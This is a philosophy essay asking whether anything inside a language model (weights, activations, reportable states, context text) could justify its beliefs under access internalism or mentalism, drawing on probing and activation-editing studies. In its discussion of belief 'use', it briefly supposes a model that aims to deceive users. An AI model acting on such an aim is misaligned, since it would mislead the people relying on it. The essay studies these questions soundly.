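# Access Internalism, Mentalism and What Is Accessible to a Language Model

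## Justification, internalism and the parts of a language model

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. One of its central concepts is justification, which is roughly what a well-grounded belief has and a lucky guess lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* uses the belief that the sky is blue as an example. Someone who believes this because of a guess or a horoscope has a true belief without justification, while someone who sees a blue sky, or remembers seeing one, has a good reason for the belief and is justified. A justified belief can also be false. A physicist of the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments, and knew that every colleague accepted them, was plausibly justified in believing Newtonian physics, which turned out to be false. So checking whether answers are correct, even many of them, is not enough to establish whether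 the beliefs behind them are justified.

A justifier is a state or fact that helps justify a belief. Suppose someone comes back from the local park and tells you that a flock of Canada geese has landed there, and you believe it. In this example, from an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, the testimony is a justifier for your belief. Your understanding of what a goose is isn't a justifier because, although you need it to have the belief, it gives you no reason to think that there are geese in the park.

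Internalism is the view that what justifies a belief lies inside the believer. Externalism is the view that factors outside the believer's mind or awareness can affect whether the belief is justified. Suppose two listeners hear the same words in the same tone from different speakers, have the same memories of past conversations and trust their speakers equally. The first listener's speaker is a careful observer, while the second's makes things up and has never been caught. An internalist will say that the listeners are equally justified, since nothing inside them differs. An externalist can say that only the first is justified. On a simple externalist theory, classically stated by Alvin Goldman in 1979, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process, meaning one that tends to yield true beliefs, produced or sustains it. The believer need not be able to find out that the process is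 reliable.

Internalists disagree about what "inside" means. Access internalism is the view that justifiers must be available to the believer's awareness or reflection. Mentalism is the view that the same things are justified for any two believers who are mentally exactly alike. Your memory of what you heard about the geese counts as inside on both views, because it is part of your mental life and you can call it to mind. The two views can differ on mental states that the believer cannot call to mind, and a language model, if it has mental states at all, may have many of those.

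Neither access internalism nor mentalism treats everything physically inside the believer as internal. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the acidity of a person's blood as an example. Philosophers of mind may class it as internal because it is inside the body, but epistemologists may class it as external because it does not directly shape the person's perspective and the person cannot discover it by reflection. Likewise, a number is not a justifier merely because it is stored in a computer's memory.

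Having justification to believe something is different from believing it justifiably. In a case from Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, someone knows that Simon said he would be home and that Simon is reliable. She has justification to believe that he is home even if the thought never occurs to her. To believe it justifiably, she must also hold the belief on the basis of those reasons and not, say, on a whim. The question about language models here concerns having justification, which is also what internalists and externalists mainly argue about.

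### One question on its way through a network

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, one scheme keeps "beautiful" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The model's weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how its network turns inputs into activations and outputs. In the main phase of training, an algorithm makes the model predict each next token in a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights don't change when the model later answers a question.

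In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) followed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers. The model first looks up a vector, here a list of 2,560 numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. In a model of this kind, attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vector for "Dallas" can draw on "the capital of the state containing" but not on the "is" that follows. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

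Each layer adds its result to the vector it received and leaves the old content in the sum. If *h*(*n*) is a token's vector after layer *n*, and *F* is what that layer computes, then

*h*(*n*) = *h*(*n* − 1) + *F*(*h*(*n* − 1)).

The vector at the top is therefore the starting vector plus every addition made to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer and token while it processes an input. If the prompt asks about Oakland instead of Dallas, the weights stay the same and the activations change. At the top of the stack, the program converts the last token's vector into output probabilities. For the Dallas prompt, "Austin" gets 92%.

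Researchers can partly inspect what happens in between. Zahedi and colleagues used a lens, a tool that takes a vector from partway up the network and estimates which words it makes more likely. Their main lens does this by averaging, over many prompts, how a small change at that layer affects the output. At the "Dallas" token, "Texas" is among the lens's top five words from layer 6, long before any capital appears. At the final token ("is"), "Texas" appears at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. The network seems to use "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin".

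Such a reading could still mislead, so they also edited the activations. At the "Dallas" token, in layer 21, they replaced the part of the vector that stands for Texas with the corresponding part for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 89%. Across 40 pairs of American states, the same edit produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random edits never did. When they made the swap at the final token, where "Texas" is just as readable, it produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California". The network therefore worked out the capital only from the representation at the earlier token.

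The same point applies to probes, which are small classifiers that outside researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but does not show whether the network uses it for its final prediction. They call this the causal gap.

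It is unclear how typical the route through Texas is. Zahedi and colleagues tested only one small model, and their results for cities outside the United States were mixed. In 77% of those cases, the capital became readable at the final token no later than the country did, as one would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's token still redirected the answer in 98% of pairs.

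There is better evidence across models for a more modest claim, that the pieces of information needed for an answer take effect at different layers. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, gave four models simple prompts such as "The capital of France is" and replaced the final token's vector with one from another prompt. The models began to answer "French" when the vector came from a prompt about the language of France and was copied in the middle layers. Copying a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan did almost nothing in the middle layers and produced "Tokyo" only 10 to 16 layers later. The information about the country was already present at the country's own token, where copying worked 90 to 100% of the time in early layers, but it reached the final token late.

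This fits an older account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). On their account, early layers add facts about the subject to its vector, and attention later extracts the fact needed to answer the prompt. When they replaced the vectors at the subject's position with less processed ones, extraction in GPT-2 fell by up to half. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) complicates this account, because the smallest set of layers sufficient to retrieve a fact is often not consecutive, and a single layer can take part in several retrievals. So it's risky to speak of "the state the model was in when it answered". Even the Dallas prompt, with about ten tokens and 34 layers, involves several hundred vectors, and the fact about Texas has no single location among them.

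### The written answer

Once it has the probabilities, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The model's context window is the text it can read while it produces its next token, including what it has already written.

This loop allows a model to produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written out before its final answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." Each written step becomes input for everything after it. van Duijn and colleagues recount an early experiment in which prompts with worked examples of such steps raised accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems from 16% to 47%. When the steps are written out, a user can read "Texas" in the text without any lens.

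However, the answer may not come from the written steps. Zahedi and colleagues gave the Gemma model 400 questions with an instruction to think step by step, and looked at the 258 it got right. For each, they checked whether a lens already ranked the final answer first somewhere in the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. It did for about 90% of questions that needed one fact, around 40% of those that combined two facts, and 53 or 63% of those with several steps in a row, depending on the lens. Plausible wrong answers ranked first at most 5% of the time on all of these. On puzzles that required putting objects in order, the right answer ranked first in only 5 to 7% of cases, less often than the wrong one, and the model seems to have needed its written steps to reach it. The experiment involved no edits, so it doesn't show that the early answer caused the final one, or that the written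 steps had no effect when the answer was already present.

### What could serve as a justifier

Whether language models have beliefs is a separate, disputed question, but suppose one believes that Austin is the capital of Texas. Could anything inside the model justify that belief in the internalist's sense? The path the Dallas question takes through the model suggests four candidates.

- Information in the weights. Training has left the network with weights that lead from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin". *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as memory held in the parameters and identifies the feed-forward layers as the main carriers of factual recall. It is there whether or not anyone is asking about Texas.
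- Activations during one pass. These include the pattern for Texas at the "Dallas" token. They exist only while the network processes a particular text, and most of them never show up in the output.
- States the model can report. Some activations may be such that the model would put their content into words if someone asked. A probe cannot settle which ones these are, since it shows what a researcher can read and not what the model can say.
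- Text in the context window. This covers the user's question, any documents supplied with it, and the model's own chain of thought.

The candidates overlap, since a reportable state is itself a pattern of activations, and text in the context window affects the next token only through the activations it produces. But they pose different problems for an internalist. Weights are the closest thing in a model to long-stored human knowledge, and stored knowledge is difficult for internalism even in the human case. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who learned in elementary school that Illinois was Lincoln's home state and has probably long since forgotten how she learned it. Her belief seems justified, but it isn't obvious what she could now call to mind to justify it. Text raises nearly the opposite problem, because it's easy to see how a model could access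 a sentence in its context window, but much less clear that the sentence is part of a mental life.

How the causal gap bears on these candidates depends on the distinction between having justification and believing on that basis. Silva and Oliveira write about people, and applying their distinction to networks is a further step, but the parallel seems fair. A person can have excellent reasons that play no part in why she believes something. Similarly, the "Texas" representation at the final token could still give the model justification even though the model does not compute its answer from it. The gap does count against saying that the model believes "Austin" on the basis of that representation. The finding also doesn't support the stronger claim that whatever a researcher can read is available to the model. A doctor can measure the acidity of a patient's blood, for example, but the patient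 has no access to it by reflection.

A model's track record is not one of the four. If a model names the right capital 99 times in 100, an externalist might say that this reliability is enough to justify its answers. But reliability is a relation between the answers and the world, so two models that are alike on the inside could differ in reliability if the facts were different where they are. An internalist therefore has to find the justification in the weights, the activations or the text, or conclude that the model has none.

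## What access internalism and mentalism each require

An internalist who hopes to find justification in a model's weights, activations or text needs a test for what counts as inside the believer. For a long time internalists used two tests without distinguishing them. *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee 2001) separated them by comparing other philosophers' definitions. Laurence BonJour wrote that an internalist theory requires every factor needed for justification to be "cognitively accessible to that person, internal to his cognitive perspective". Robert Audi wrote that justification is grounded in what is internal to the mind, in a sense that makes it "accessible to introspection or reflection by the subject". John Pollock wrote only that a believer's internal states are what matters, and did not mention access. Feldman and Conee called the access version accessibilism, another word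 for access internalism, and the other version mentalism.

They suspect that philosophers conflated the two views by tacitly assuming that we have special access only to mental items, and perhaps to all the mental items that could matter to justification. This assumption may be accurate enough when applied to people, but applying it to a language model requires an argument, because a network may hold a lot of information that it cannot report.

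### Theses S and M

Feldman and Conee prefer to define internalism as mentalism. They admit that any definition of such a recent technical term is partly a stipulation. They commit the internalist to two theses:

- S. Whether and how far a person's beliefs are justified strongly supervenes on the person's occurrent and dispositional mental states, events and conditions.
- M. If two possible individuals are exactly alike mentally, then the same beliefs are justified for them, and to the same extent.

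One family of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. For example, what a screen shows supervenes on the state of its pixels. You can't turn a picture of a goose into a picture of a duck without changing some pixels, although you can change a few pixels and still have a picture of a goose. Likewise, on S, two people can't differ in what they have justification to believe without differing mentally, although they can differ mentally (one has a headache) and still have justification for all the same beliefs about Iceland.

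The word "strongly" extends the comparison across possible worlds. For any possible worlds *w*₁ and *w*₂, any individual *x* in *w*₁ and any individual *y* in *w*₂:

if *x* and *y* have the same mental properties, then the same beliefs are justified for *x* and *y*.

S compares people in different possible worlds as well as people in the same world. It implies that if you are justified in trusting your eyes, so is anyone with exactly your mental life, even in a world where eyesight is unreliable. S therefore conflicts with any theory on which reliability alone can make a difference to justification. A weaker kind of supervenience, which compared only people in the same world, would allow you to be justified when that other person is not.

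As worded, however, S could still let outside facts affect justification. Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, so if knowing is a mental state, two people could differ mentally merely because the weather differs where they are. Egeland Harouny (2020), in *Internalism and the Nature of Justification*, therefore restricts mentalism to non-factive mental states, which can exist whether or not their content is true. This restriction excludes knowing that it is raining but allows believing it.

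S also covers both occurrent and dispositional states. An occurrent state is happening now, such as a feeling of heat. A dispositional state is one you have even when it isn't active, such as your belief that Washington is the capital of the United States while you are thinking about something else. Feldman and Conee count a theory as mentalist whether it admits both kinds as justifiers or only occurrent ones. In a language model, the nearest parallel is the distinction between temporary activations and fixed weights. The parallel is rough, and Feldman and Conee don't discuss models, but it suggests that a mentalist who admits only occurrent justifiers would exclude the weights.

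### The argument from paired cases

*Internalism Defended* argues for mentalism with five pairs of examples. In one, Bob and Ray are sitting in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe that today is very warm because they read the forecast in yesterday's newspaper. When Bob goes outside and feels the heat, his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. In another pair, an expert and a novice bird watcher get a good look at a bird and have identical visual experiences. Only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because she knows what woodpeckers look like.

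The third pair is a logic teaching assistant, who can see at once that one sentence follows from another, and a student who can't. In the fourth, Smith has excellent reasons to believe that his colleague Jones owns a Ford, but Jones is only pretending to own one. Smith's belief stays justified until he learns of the pretence. In the last pair, a man whose brain is in a vat has either a faint or a vivid false memory of his breakfast.

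Feldman and Conee conclude from these cases that every change that creates or strengthens justification either brings an outside fact into the mind or occurs purely within the mind. They acknowledge that they have not proved that there are no exceptions, and that their argument supports internalism but does not establish it.

The pairs support mentalism less if other views can explain them too, and a reliabilist can explain at least two of them. Feeling the heat is a more reliable way of finding out about today's weather than reading yesterday's forecast, and an expert's eye for woodpeckers is more reliable than a novice's guess. None of the five pairs keeps two minds exactly alike while varying the reliability of their sources. Internalists and externalists disagree about pairs of that kind, such as the two listeners with the careful and the lying informant. The five pairs do make a good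 case for the narrower claim that many outside facts have no effect on justification until the person registers them. For example, the heat outside made no difference to Bob's justification until he left the lobby, and Jones's pretending made none until it was found out.

The bird watchers also create a difficulty within mentalism. The expert and the novice have the same visual experiences, so the expert's advantage must lie in her background knowledge, much of which is presumably stored rather than conscious. Yet Conee and Feldman later defended a stricter view, on which only current conscious experience is evidence. Smithies, in *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*, discusses a case that Feldman used to motivate it. Your friend Jones assures you that you can manage the hike to Precarious Peak, and you believe him. You have a stored memory that Jones tends to overestimate your abilities,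 but you don't recall it. Feldman holds that your belief is justified at that moment. The memory is no more part of your evidence than an unopened guidebook in your pocket, though you may be at fault for not consulting either. Smithies objects that this view makes it hard to explain how experts know more than novices who have the same experiences. If he is right, stored information can justify beliefs, at least in people.

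### What kind of access?

The usual case for an access requirement starts from BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant who reliably senses where the President is but doesn't know he has this power. Norman believes that the President is in New York, though he has no evidence for or against it. *The Problem with Trusting Unfamiliar Faculties* (Egeland 2020) reports that most philosophers seem to judge this true belief no better justified than a hunch. Access internalists explain this judgment by Norman's inability to tell what supports his belief.

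Many standard definitions of accessibilism require only that a believer have access to the justifier. Egeland (the same philosopher as Egeland Harouny) also requires access to the facts about which beliefs the justifier supports and how strongly. He imagines a man called Johnny who remembers a trustworthy geography teacher telling him that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland, but who has no access to the fact that this memory supports believing it. Johnny can call up the memory, so he has the access that the standard definitions require. Egeland thinks this is not enough, because from Johnny's perspective he has no reason to hold the belief.

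William Alston took the opposite side. His "internalist externalism" requires the believer to have access to the ground of a belief, but not to what makes it a good ground, namely its reliable connection to the truth. Smithies, in *Why Justification Matters*, argues that this position is unstable. Alston held that the concept of justification matters to us because of critical reflection, the practice of challenging our beliefs and dropping those that fail. But if you can always tell what you are experiencing, but not which beliefs the experience justifies, you can't use your experiences to decide which beliefs to keep. This is a good argument against Alston, but it has less force against someone who denies that the concept exists to serve critical reflection.

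Definitions also differ on how much must be accessible. BonJour's wording covers all the factors needed for justification. Michael Bergmann, a critic of the requirement, formulates it so that the believer need only be aware, or potentially aware, of something that contributes. (His dilemma for internalists turns on whether this awareness must include seeing the justifier as relevant.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes internalism as the view that a person either is or can be aware of the basis of a belief. Requiring actual awareness is much more demanding than requiring only the ability to become aware. As Egeland recounts, BonJour held in his 1985 book that a belief is justified only if the believer also has justified beliefs that it has a certain feature and that most beliefs with this feature are true. Together these two premises give the believer an argument that the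 belief is probably true. But if the premises must be justified in the same way, the believer needs further beliefs about them, and so on without end. Roderick Chisholm required only that the believer be able to find out, by reflecting, whether a belief is justified. This still seems to leave out small children and animals, who appear to have justified beliefs but can't reflect on justification.

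Egeland and Smithies avoid both problems by giving up the psychological notion of access. Write J*p* for "one has justification to believe that *p*". Smithies defines accessibilism as

J*p* ↔ JJ*p*,

which means that you have justification to believe something if and only if you have justification to believe that you have it. Egeland commits himself only to the left-to-right half. As having justification doesn't require having the belief, nobody has to form an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and a child doesn't have to form even one.

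Egeland also suggests how the extra justification could arise. Suppose a visual experience *e* gives you justification to believe that there is a chessboard in front of you. Introspection gives you justification to believe that you have *e*, and reflection gives you justification to believe that *e* supports the chessboard belief. Together these give you justification to believe that you have justification for the chessboard belief.

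Smithies argues for the principle by reductio. Suppose you have justification to believe that it is raining, but no justification to believe that you have it. Then, he reasons, you must have justification either to deny that you have it or to suspend judgement. Combining these justifications would give you justification to believe either "It's raining, but I have no justification to believe that it is" or "It's raining, but it's an open question whether I have justification to believe it". It would be absurd to believe either, so the supposed situation is impossible. A critic can question the combining step, because an author may have justification for each claim in a book without having justification to believe that all of them are true. Smithies replies that combining justifications can fail in some cases without failing in this one, and that believing the two halves separately would be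 just as irrational. He also assumes that anyone who lacks justification to believe a proposition has justification to deny it or suspend judgement. This assumption is natural for a person considering the question, but less obvious for a system that may have no view of itself.

On this reading, the access requirement is difficult to test on a model. Smithies holds that a subject can have justification without being able to reflect, so a model's failure to report a state would not show that it lacks access in his sense. A successful report would not show much either, unless the model's reports count as introspection. Egeland's suggestion that the extra justification comes from introspection and reflection is somewhat easier to apply, because we can ask whether a model has anything that plays those roles.

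Potential awareness sounds easier to test, but considering a matter can create the thing you notice. The fact that you would notice something if you considered the matter therefore doesn't show that you already have access to it. Smithies makes a related point against Feldman's account of stored knowledge. You don't now know the proposition "I am now thinking about rhubarb", although you would know it if you thought of it. Similarly, asking a language model a question changes the text it processes and therefore its activations, so a correct answer about a state may report something the question has just produced.

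Access internalism also restricts how a person may gain access to their justification. Audi mentions introspection or reflection. Egeland accepts any route that does not depend on the senses. Smithies reserves the name "access internalism" for a requirement stronger than accessibilism, namely that one's justification must be available through reflection alone. Reflection here means introspection together with a priori reasoning, which needs no evidence from experience. Bartholain (2023), in *Externalist Internalism*, defends a non-standard access internalism based on a more permissive notion she calls "ready access". She argues that if people's surroundings partly determine which mental states they are in, they lack even ready access to those states, because they can't discriminate them from the states they would be in elsewhere.

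### Why neither view entails the other

Using Smithies's broad definition of accessibilism, one can accept or reject each view independently of the other.

| | Mentalism accepted | Mentalism rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibilism accepted | Smithies: you remember seeing eggs in the fridge, the memory gives you justification to expect eggs for breakfast, and introspection reveals the memory. | Gibbons: you have the same memory, but an unread sign on the fridge says that the eggs are gone, and this removes your justification. |
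| Accessibilism rejected | Feldman and Conee's mentalism permits this: a memory that no effort can bring to mind still affects what is justified for you. | Simple reliabilism: the listener with the careful informant is justified and the listener with the undetected liar is not, though neither can tell the difference. |

The lower left cell follows from the definitions. S requires that justifiers be mental, but not that anyone be able to detect them. Feldman and Conee's theses allow a wholly inaccessible memory to justify a belief, but the two philosophers don't argue that one does. A believer whose justification depended on such a memory might have no justification to believe that she had that justification.

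The upper right cell is more surprising. Gibbons (2006) argues in *Access Externalism* that an outside fact can by itself affect justification. In his example, which Smithies discusses, the sign on the fridge is in plain view and you should have seen it. You are in a position to know that there are no eggs, so you lack justification to expect them, even though someone with exactly your memories but no sign would have that justification. Smithies replies that "should" is ambiguous. He says you should expect eggs given the evidence you have, and your mistake was to gather too little evidence. This is a fair objection to the example, but the independence of the two views doesn't depend on the example.

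Smithies gives a cleaner proof using an implausible theory borrowed from Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa, on which people have justification to believe all truths and nothing else. If J*p* is true, then people have justification to believe it, so JJ*p* is true. Conversely, if JJ*p* is true, then J*p* must be true, because people have justification to believe only truths. The theory therefore satisfies J*p* ↔ JJ*p*. It violates M, because two people with exactly the same mental life could live in worlds where different things are true.

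Access internalism and mentalism are less clearly independent when access is through reflection alone. If reflection can reveal only a person's mental states and necessary truths, it is hard to see how two mental duplicates could differ in what reflection gives them justification to believe. Relatedly, Feldman and Conee say that accessibilism counts as a view about what is internal only with the added claim that what is accessible is always internal to something, presumably the mind.

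### Awareness, rational relations or causes?

Madison argues in *Epistemic Internalism* that the paired cases for mentalism persuade us only if we already assume that awareness matters. To see why, suppose that when Bob steps outside, the heat puts him in a mental state that he cannot notice in any way. He feels nothing, and if someone asked him about the weather, he would mention only the forecast. It is no longer obvious that his belief is better justified than Ray's. The original example may have worked because the mental difference was also a difference in what Bob was aware of.

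A mentalist can reply that awareness is itself mental. If Bob's awareness of the heat makes a difference, then he and Ray differ mentally, as M requires. This reply keeps the cases from refuting M, but it gives no reason to accept unnoticeable mental states as justifiers. So if some activation in a language model turned out to be a mental state that the model was unaware of, the paired cases would offer little support for treating it as a justifier.

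Brie Gertler makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism* (2015), she argues that the debate about whether a thinker's surroundings help determine the content of her thoughts wrongly focuses on her access to those thoughts. On Gertler's account, the two sides disagree about whether outside factors matter to the rational relations between first-order thoughts, which are thoughts about the world and not about other thoughts. In a standard example, someone can rationally believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is, although both are Venus. To explain why this is rational, we need to know how her two thoughts are related, but not obviously whether she can introspect them.

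If the same holds for justification, what matters is whether a network's "Texas" representation stands in the right relation to the answer "Austin", regardless of what the model can report. Extending Gertler's argument to justification and to models is a further step, though, and an access internalist has a good reply. One thought can support another without the thinker knowing it, as with Johnny and his geography teacher. Someone who thinks Johnny lacks justification will require access as well as the right relation.

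McAllister, in *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, understands accessibility causally. A driver sees the brake lights of the car in front and immediately believes that the car is braking. She doesn't need to reflect on her visual experience, because the experience can cause the belief simply by occurring. Building on ideas from Pollock, McAllister calls such states directly accessible to her rational belief-forming systems, and proposes that justification supervenes on all and only such mental states.

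The full definition is narrower than the driving example suggests. A state is directly accessible only if it can be the most immediate cause of a rationally formed belief, in a complete explanation that includes nothing superfluous. Suppose a man believes that his laundry is done because the dryer went off. He would not have formed the belief if it had gone off without his hearing it, so the dryer's going off is not the immediate cause. Hearing the dryer go off on a Wednesday doesn't qualify either, because the day made no difference. Even hearing it doesn't qualify if "hearing" implies a real sound, because he would have formed the same belief if it had only seemed to him that the dryer went off.

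This definition excludes mental states that a believer's thinking cannot register, which mentalism about non-factive states includes. The definition also doesn't rely on the contested assumption that people can always tell which mental states they are in. An access internalist may answer that being moved by a reason differs from being aware of it, and that only someone who is aware of it can check it. McAllister's best response is that people form most of their beliefs as the driver does. If every belief needed a prior belief about one's own experience, that prior belief would need another, and nobody could start forming beliefs.

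McAllister's explanations cite only states that everyday psychology attributes to whole people, such as beliefs and perceptions, and exclude mechanisms in the brain. Editing a language model's "Texas" representation changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", but an activation with such an effect would meet this causal standard only if it were also a state of that kind. Gibbons likewise notes that, for an internalist, brain states bear on justification only through the difference they make to a person's inner life.

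### Hila's claim about language models

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) applies an access requirement directly to language models. Hila's internalism combines both views by requiring that justifiers be mental states to which the believer has internal access. On this account, models resemble reliable transmitters of information that people have already justified, and they have something like the simpler knowledge of animals. But they lack what Hila calls reflective knowledge, because they have no access to the basis of their knowledge.

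Hila explains this lack in three ways that are not equivalent. The first is that models have no access to the reasons why their knowledge is well founded, that is, to the fact that a justifier justifies. The second is that a model would need "internal reflective access" to its representations, which is access to the justifiers themselves. The third is that a model must be able to represent to itself the conditions under which it learns. Following Ernest Sosa, Hila defines reflective knowledge as including awareness that one's way of forming beliefs is reliable. Most access internalists require less than this third condition. Few people could describe how they learned that Illinois was Lincoln's home state, let alone vouch for the reliability of the process. Hila accepts that people take most of what they know on trust from others, so the contrast with models must concern a general capacity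 for reflection rather than a record of how each belief arose.

Hila's reasons for denying models this capacity are not very strong. Models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods is evidence that they are sometimes unreliable, but unreliability is a defect by externalist standards, and someone with full access to her evidence can still be wrong. Hila adds that reflective access "eludes mathematical formalization" and so cannot yet be engineered. But the same paper describes networks that learn their representations from data rather than having them coded by hand, so the lack of a formal theory doesn't show that training could not produce the capacity. Hila may still be right, but the denial combines several claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

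Take the answer "Austin" to the question about the state containing Dallas, and suppose again that the model believes it. The definitions above then yield a checklist, although apart from Hila none of these philosophers had language models in view:

- Is the "Texas" representation a mental state of the model? Mentalism requires this of any justifier.
- Can the model become aware of that representation? Writing "Dallas is in Texas" expresses the content. Whether it also gives the model access to the state that carried the content is a further question, and one that many definitions of access leave open.
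- Can the model become aware that the location of Dallas supports the answer "Austin"? Egeland and Smithies require justification to believe this, while Alston does not.
- Is the model aware of these things while it answers, or only able to become aware of them if someone asks? In the second case, did the state exist before the question?
- Does the model learn of the state from within, or by reading its own output as any user could? Access through reflection alone requires the former.
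- Does the representation affect the answer, and does it do so as a state of the whole model? McAllister's definition requires both, and the edit that produced "Sacramento" bears only on the first.
- Can the model assess how it came by its information and whether that process is reliable? Only Hila's definition of reflective knowledge goes this far.

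## Whether a network's representations are mental states that could justify

According to mentalism, only mental states can be justifiers, so a mentalist who wants the "Texas" representation to help justify the answer "Austin" must show that it is a mental state. The obvious candidate is a belief, presumably that Dallas is in Texas. Three facts about a piece of information in a network could bear on whether it counts as a belief. A probe may be able to decode it from the activations, the network's later computation may use it, and it may play the role that a belief plays in a person. The first fact does not imply the second, and the second does not imply the third.

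### Why decoding is not enough

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model learned to continue the lists with legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict, from the model's activations alone, whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

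Because of the causal gap, the probes could have succeeded even if the network didn't keep track of the board. The activations might carry only a record of the moves so far, and a probe that learned the rules of Othello during its own training could use that record to work out the position of every disc itself. The network might choose moves in some way that never involves the board. Or it might represent the board in one part of its activations while the probe relied on another part that the network doesn't use.

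Edits like the one on the Dallas prompt can rule this out. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that, for example, a white square read as black. The network's next moves then fit the altered board, even when they were illegal on the real one. This shows that the network used the decodable information about the board, although Goldstein and Levinstein mention later evidence that some of its skill comes from a collection of rules of thumb alongside its model of the board.

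This still doesn't make the board representation a belief. If you believe a corner square is black, you can use that belief to plan an attack, answer a question or correct someone who thinks the square is white. Othello-GPT only outputs moves, so its success with legal moves can't show that its representation has such varied uses.

### Conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. They look inside the network because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on models. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, you can offer her a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which she takes. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear that it would care about it. So Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal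 representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to determine its output. They give four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy. The decoded beliefs should be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise they could not help explain why the model performs so well.
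- Coherence. The decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, and rewording a sentence should not change them. The method should also extend to combinations of sentences. If it works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should work for the two joined by "and".
- Uniformity. The same method of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
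- Use. The model should tend to use the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, to determine what it outputs.

Accuracy alone can't identify beliefs, because other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently found something that coincided with truth only in the original data. Coherence has a similar weakness, since a representation of "most Westerners believe it" could pass the same consistency tests as a representation of "it is true". There is also weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark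 found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

Use is the hardest condition to test, because what a believer does with a belief depends on its other mental states. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform you and one that aims to deceive you, but the two would behave very differently. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a general decline in performance when a representation is pushed towards falsity. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, this is some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

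Replacing the model's Texas pattern with its California pattern in the Dallas prompt gives evidence that the model uses the Texas pattern in one kind of task. A pattern that stands for Texas is not yet a belief, because, like the word "Texas", it makes no claim by itself. At the "Dallas" token, the pattern arguably contributes the claim that Dallas is in Texas, since replacing it makes the model answer as if Dallas were in California. It would be a better candidate for a belief if the same edit also changed what the model said about Dallas's governor, its taxes and how to drive there.

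The accuracy condition raises a problem for internalists that Herrmann and Levinstein don't discuss. If accuracy were part of what made a state a belief, two identical networks could have different beliefs merely because their surroundings differed. M would then allow the outside world to affect justification, much as it would if knowing that it is raining counted as a mental state. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since whoever controls a model's training text could give it terrible beliefs that were reasonable on its evidence. They chose accuracy partly because it is easier to test. A mentalist should therefore treat accuracy as a way of finding beliefs, not as part of what a belief is.

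### Representation and dispositions to act

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's two tests is whether a model has internal states that represent the world. They argue that models meet the requirements of all the main philosophical theories of representation, which variously require that a state carry information, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. As evidence for the claim about structure, they cite Patel and Pavlick's experiment on GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After a few examples that matched names of reds to numerical colour codes, the model could also match names of blues to codes, which suggests that it had already learned how the colours relate to one another.

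Goldstein and Levinstein's other test is whether a model has robust dispositions to act, since nearly every theory explains belief partly by what it leads the believer to do. For a chatbot, this depends on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive but conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

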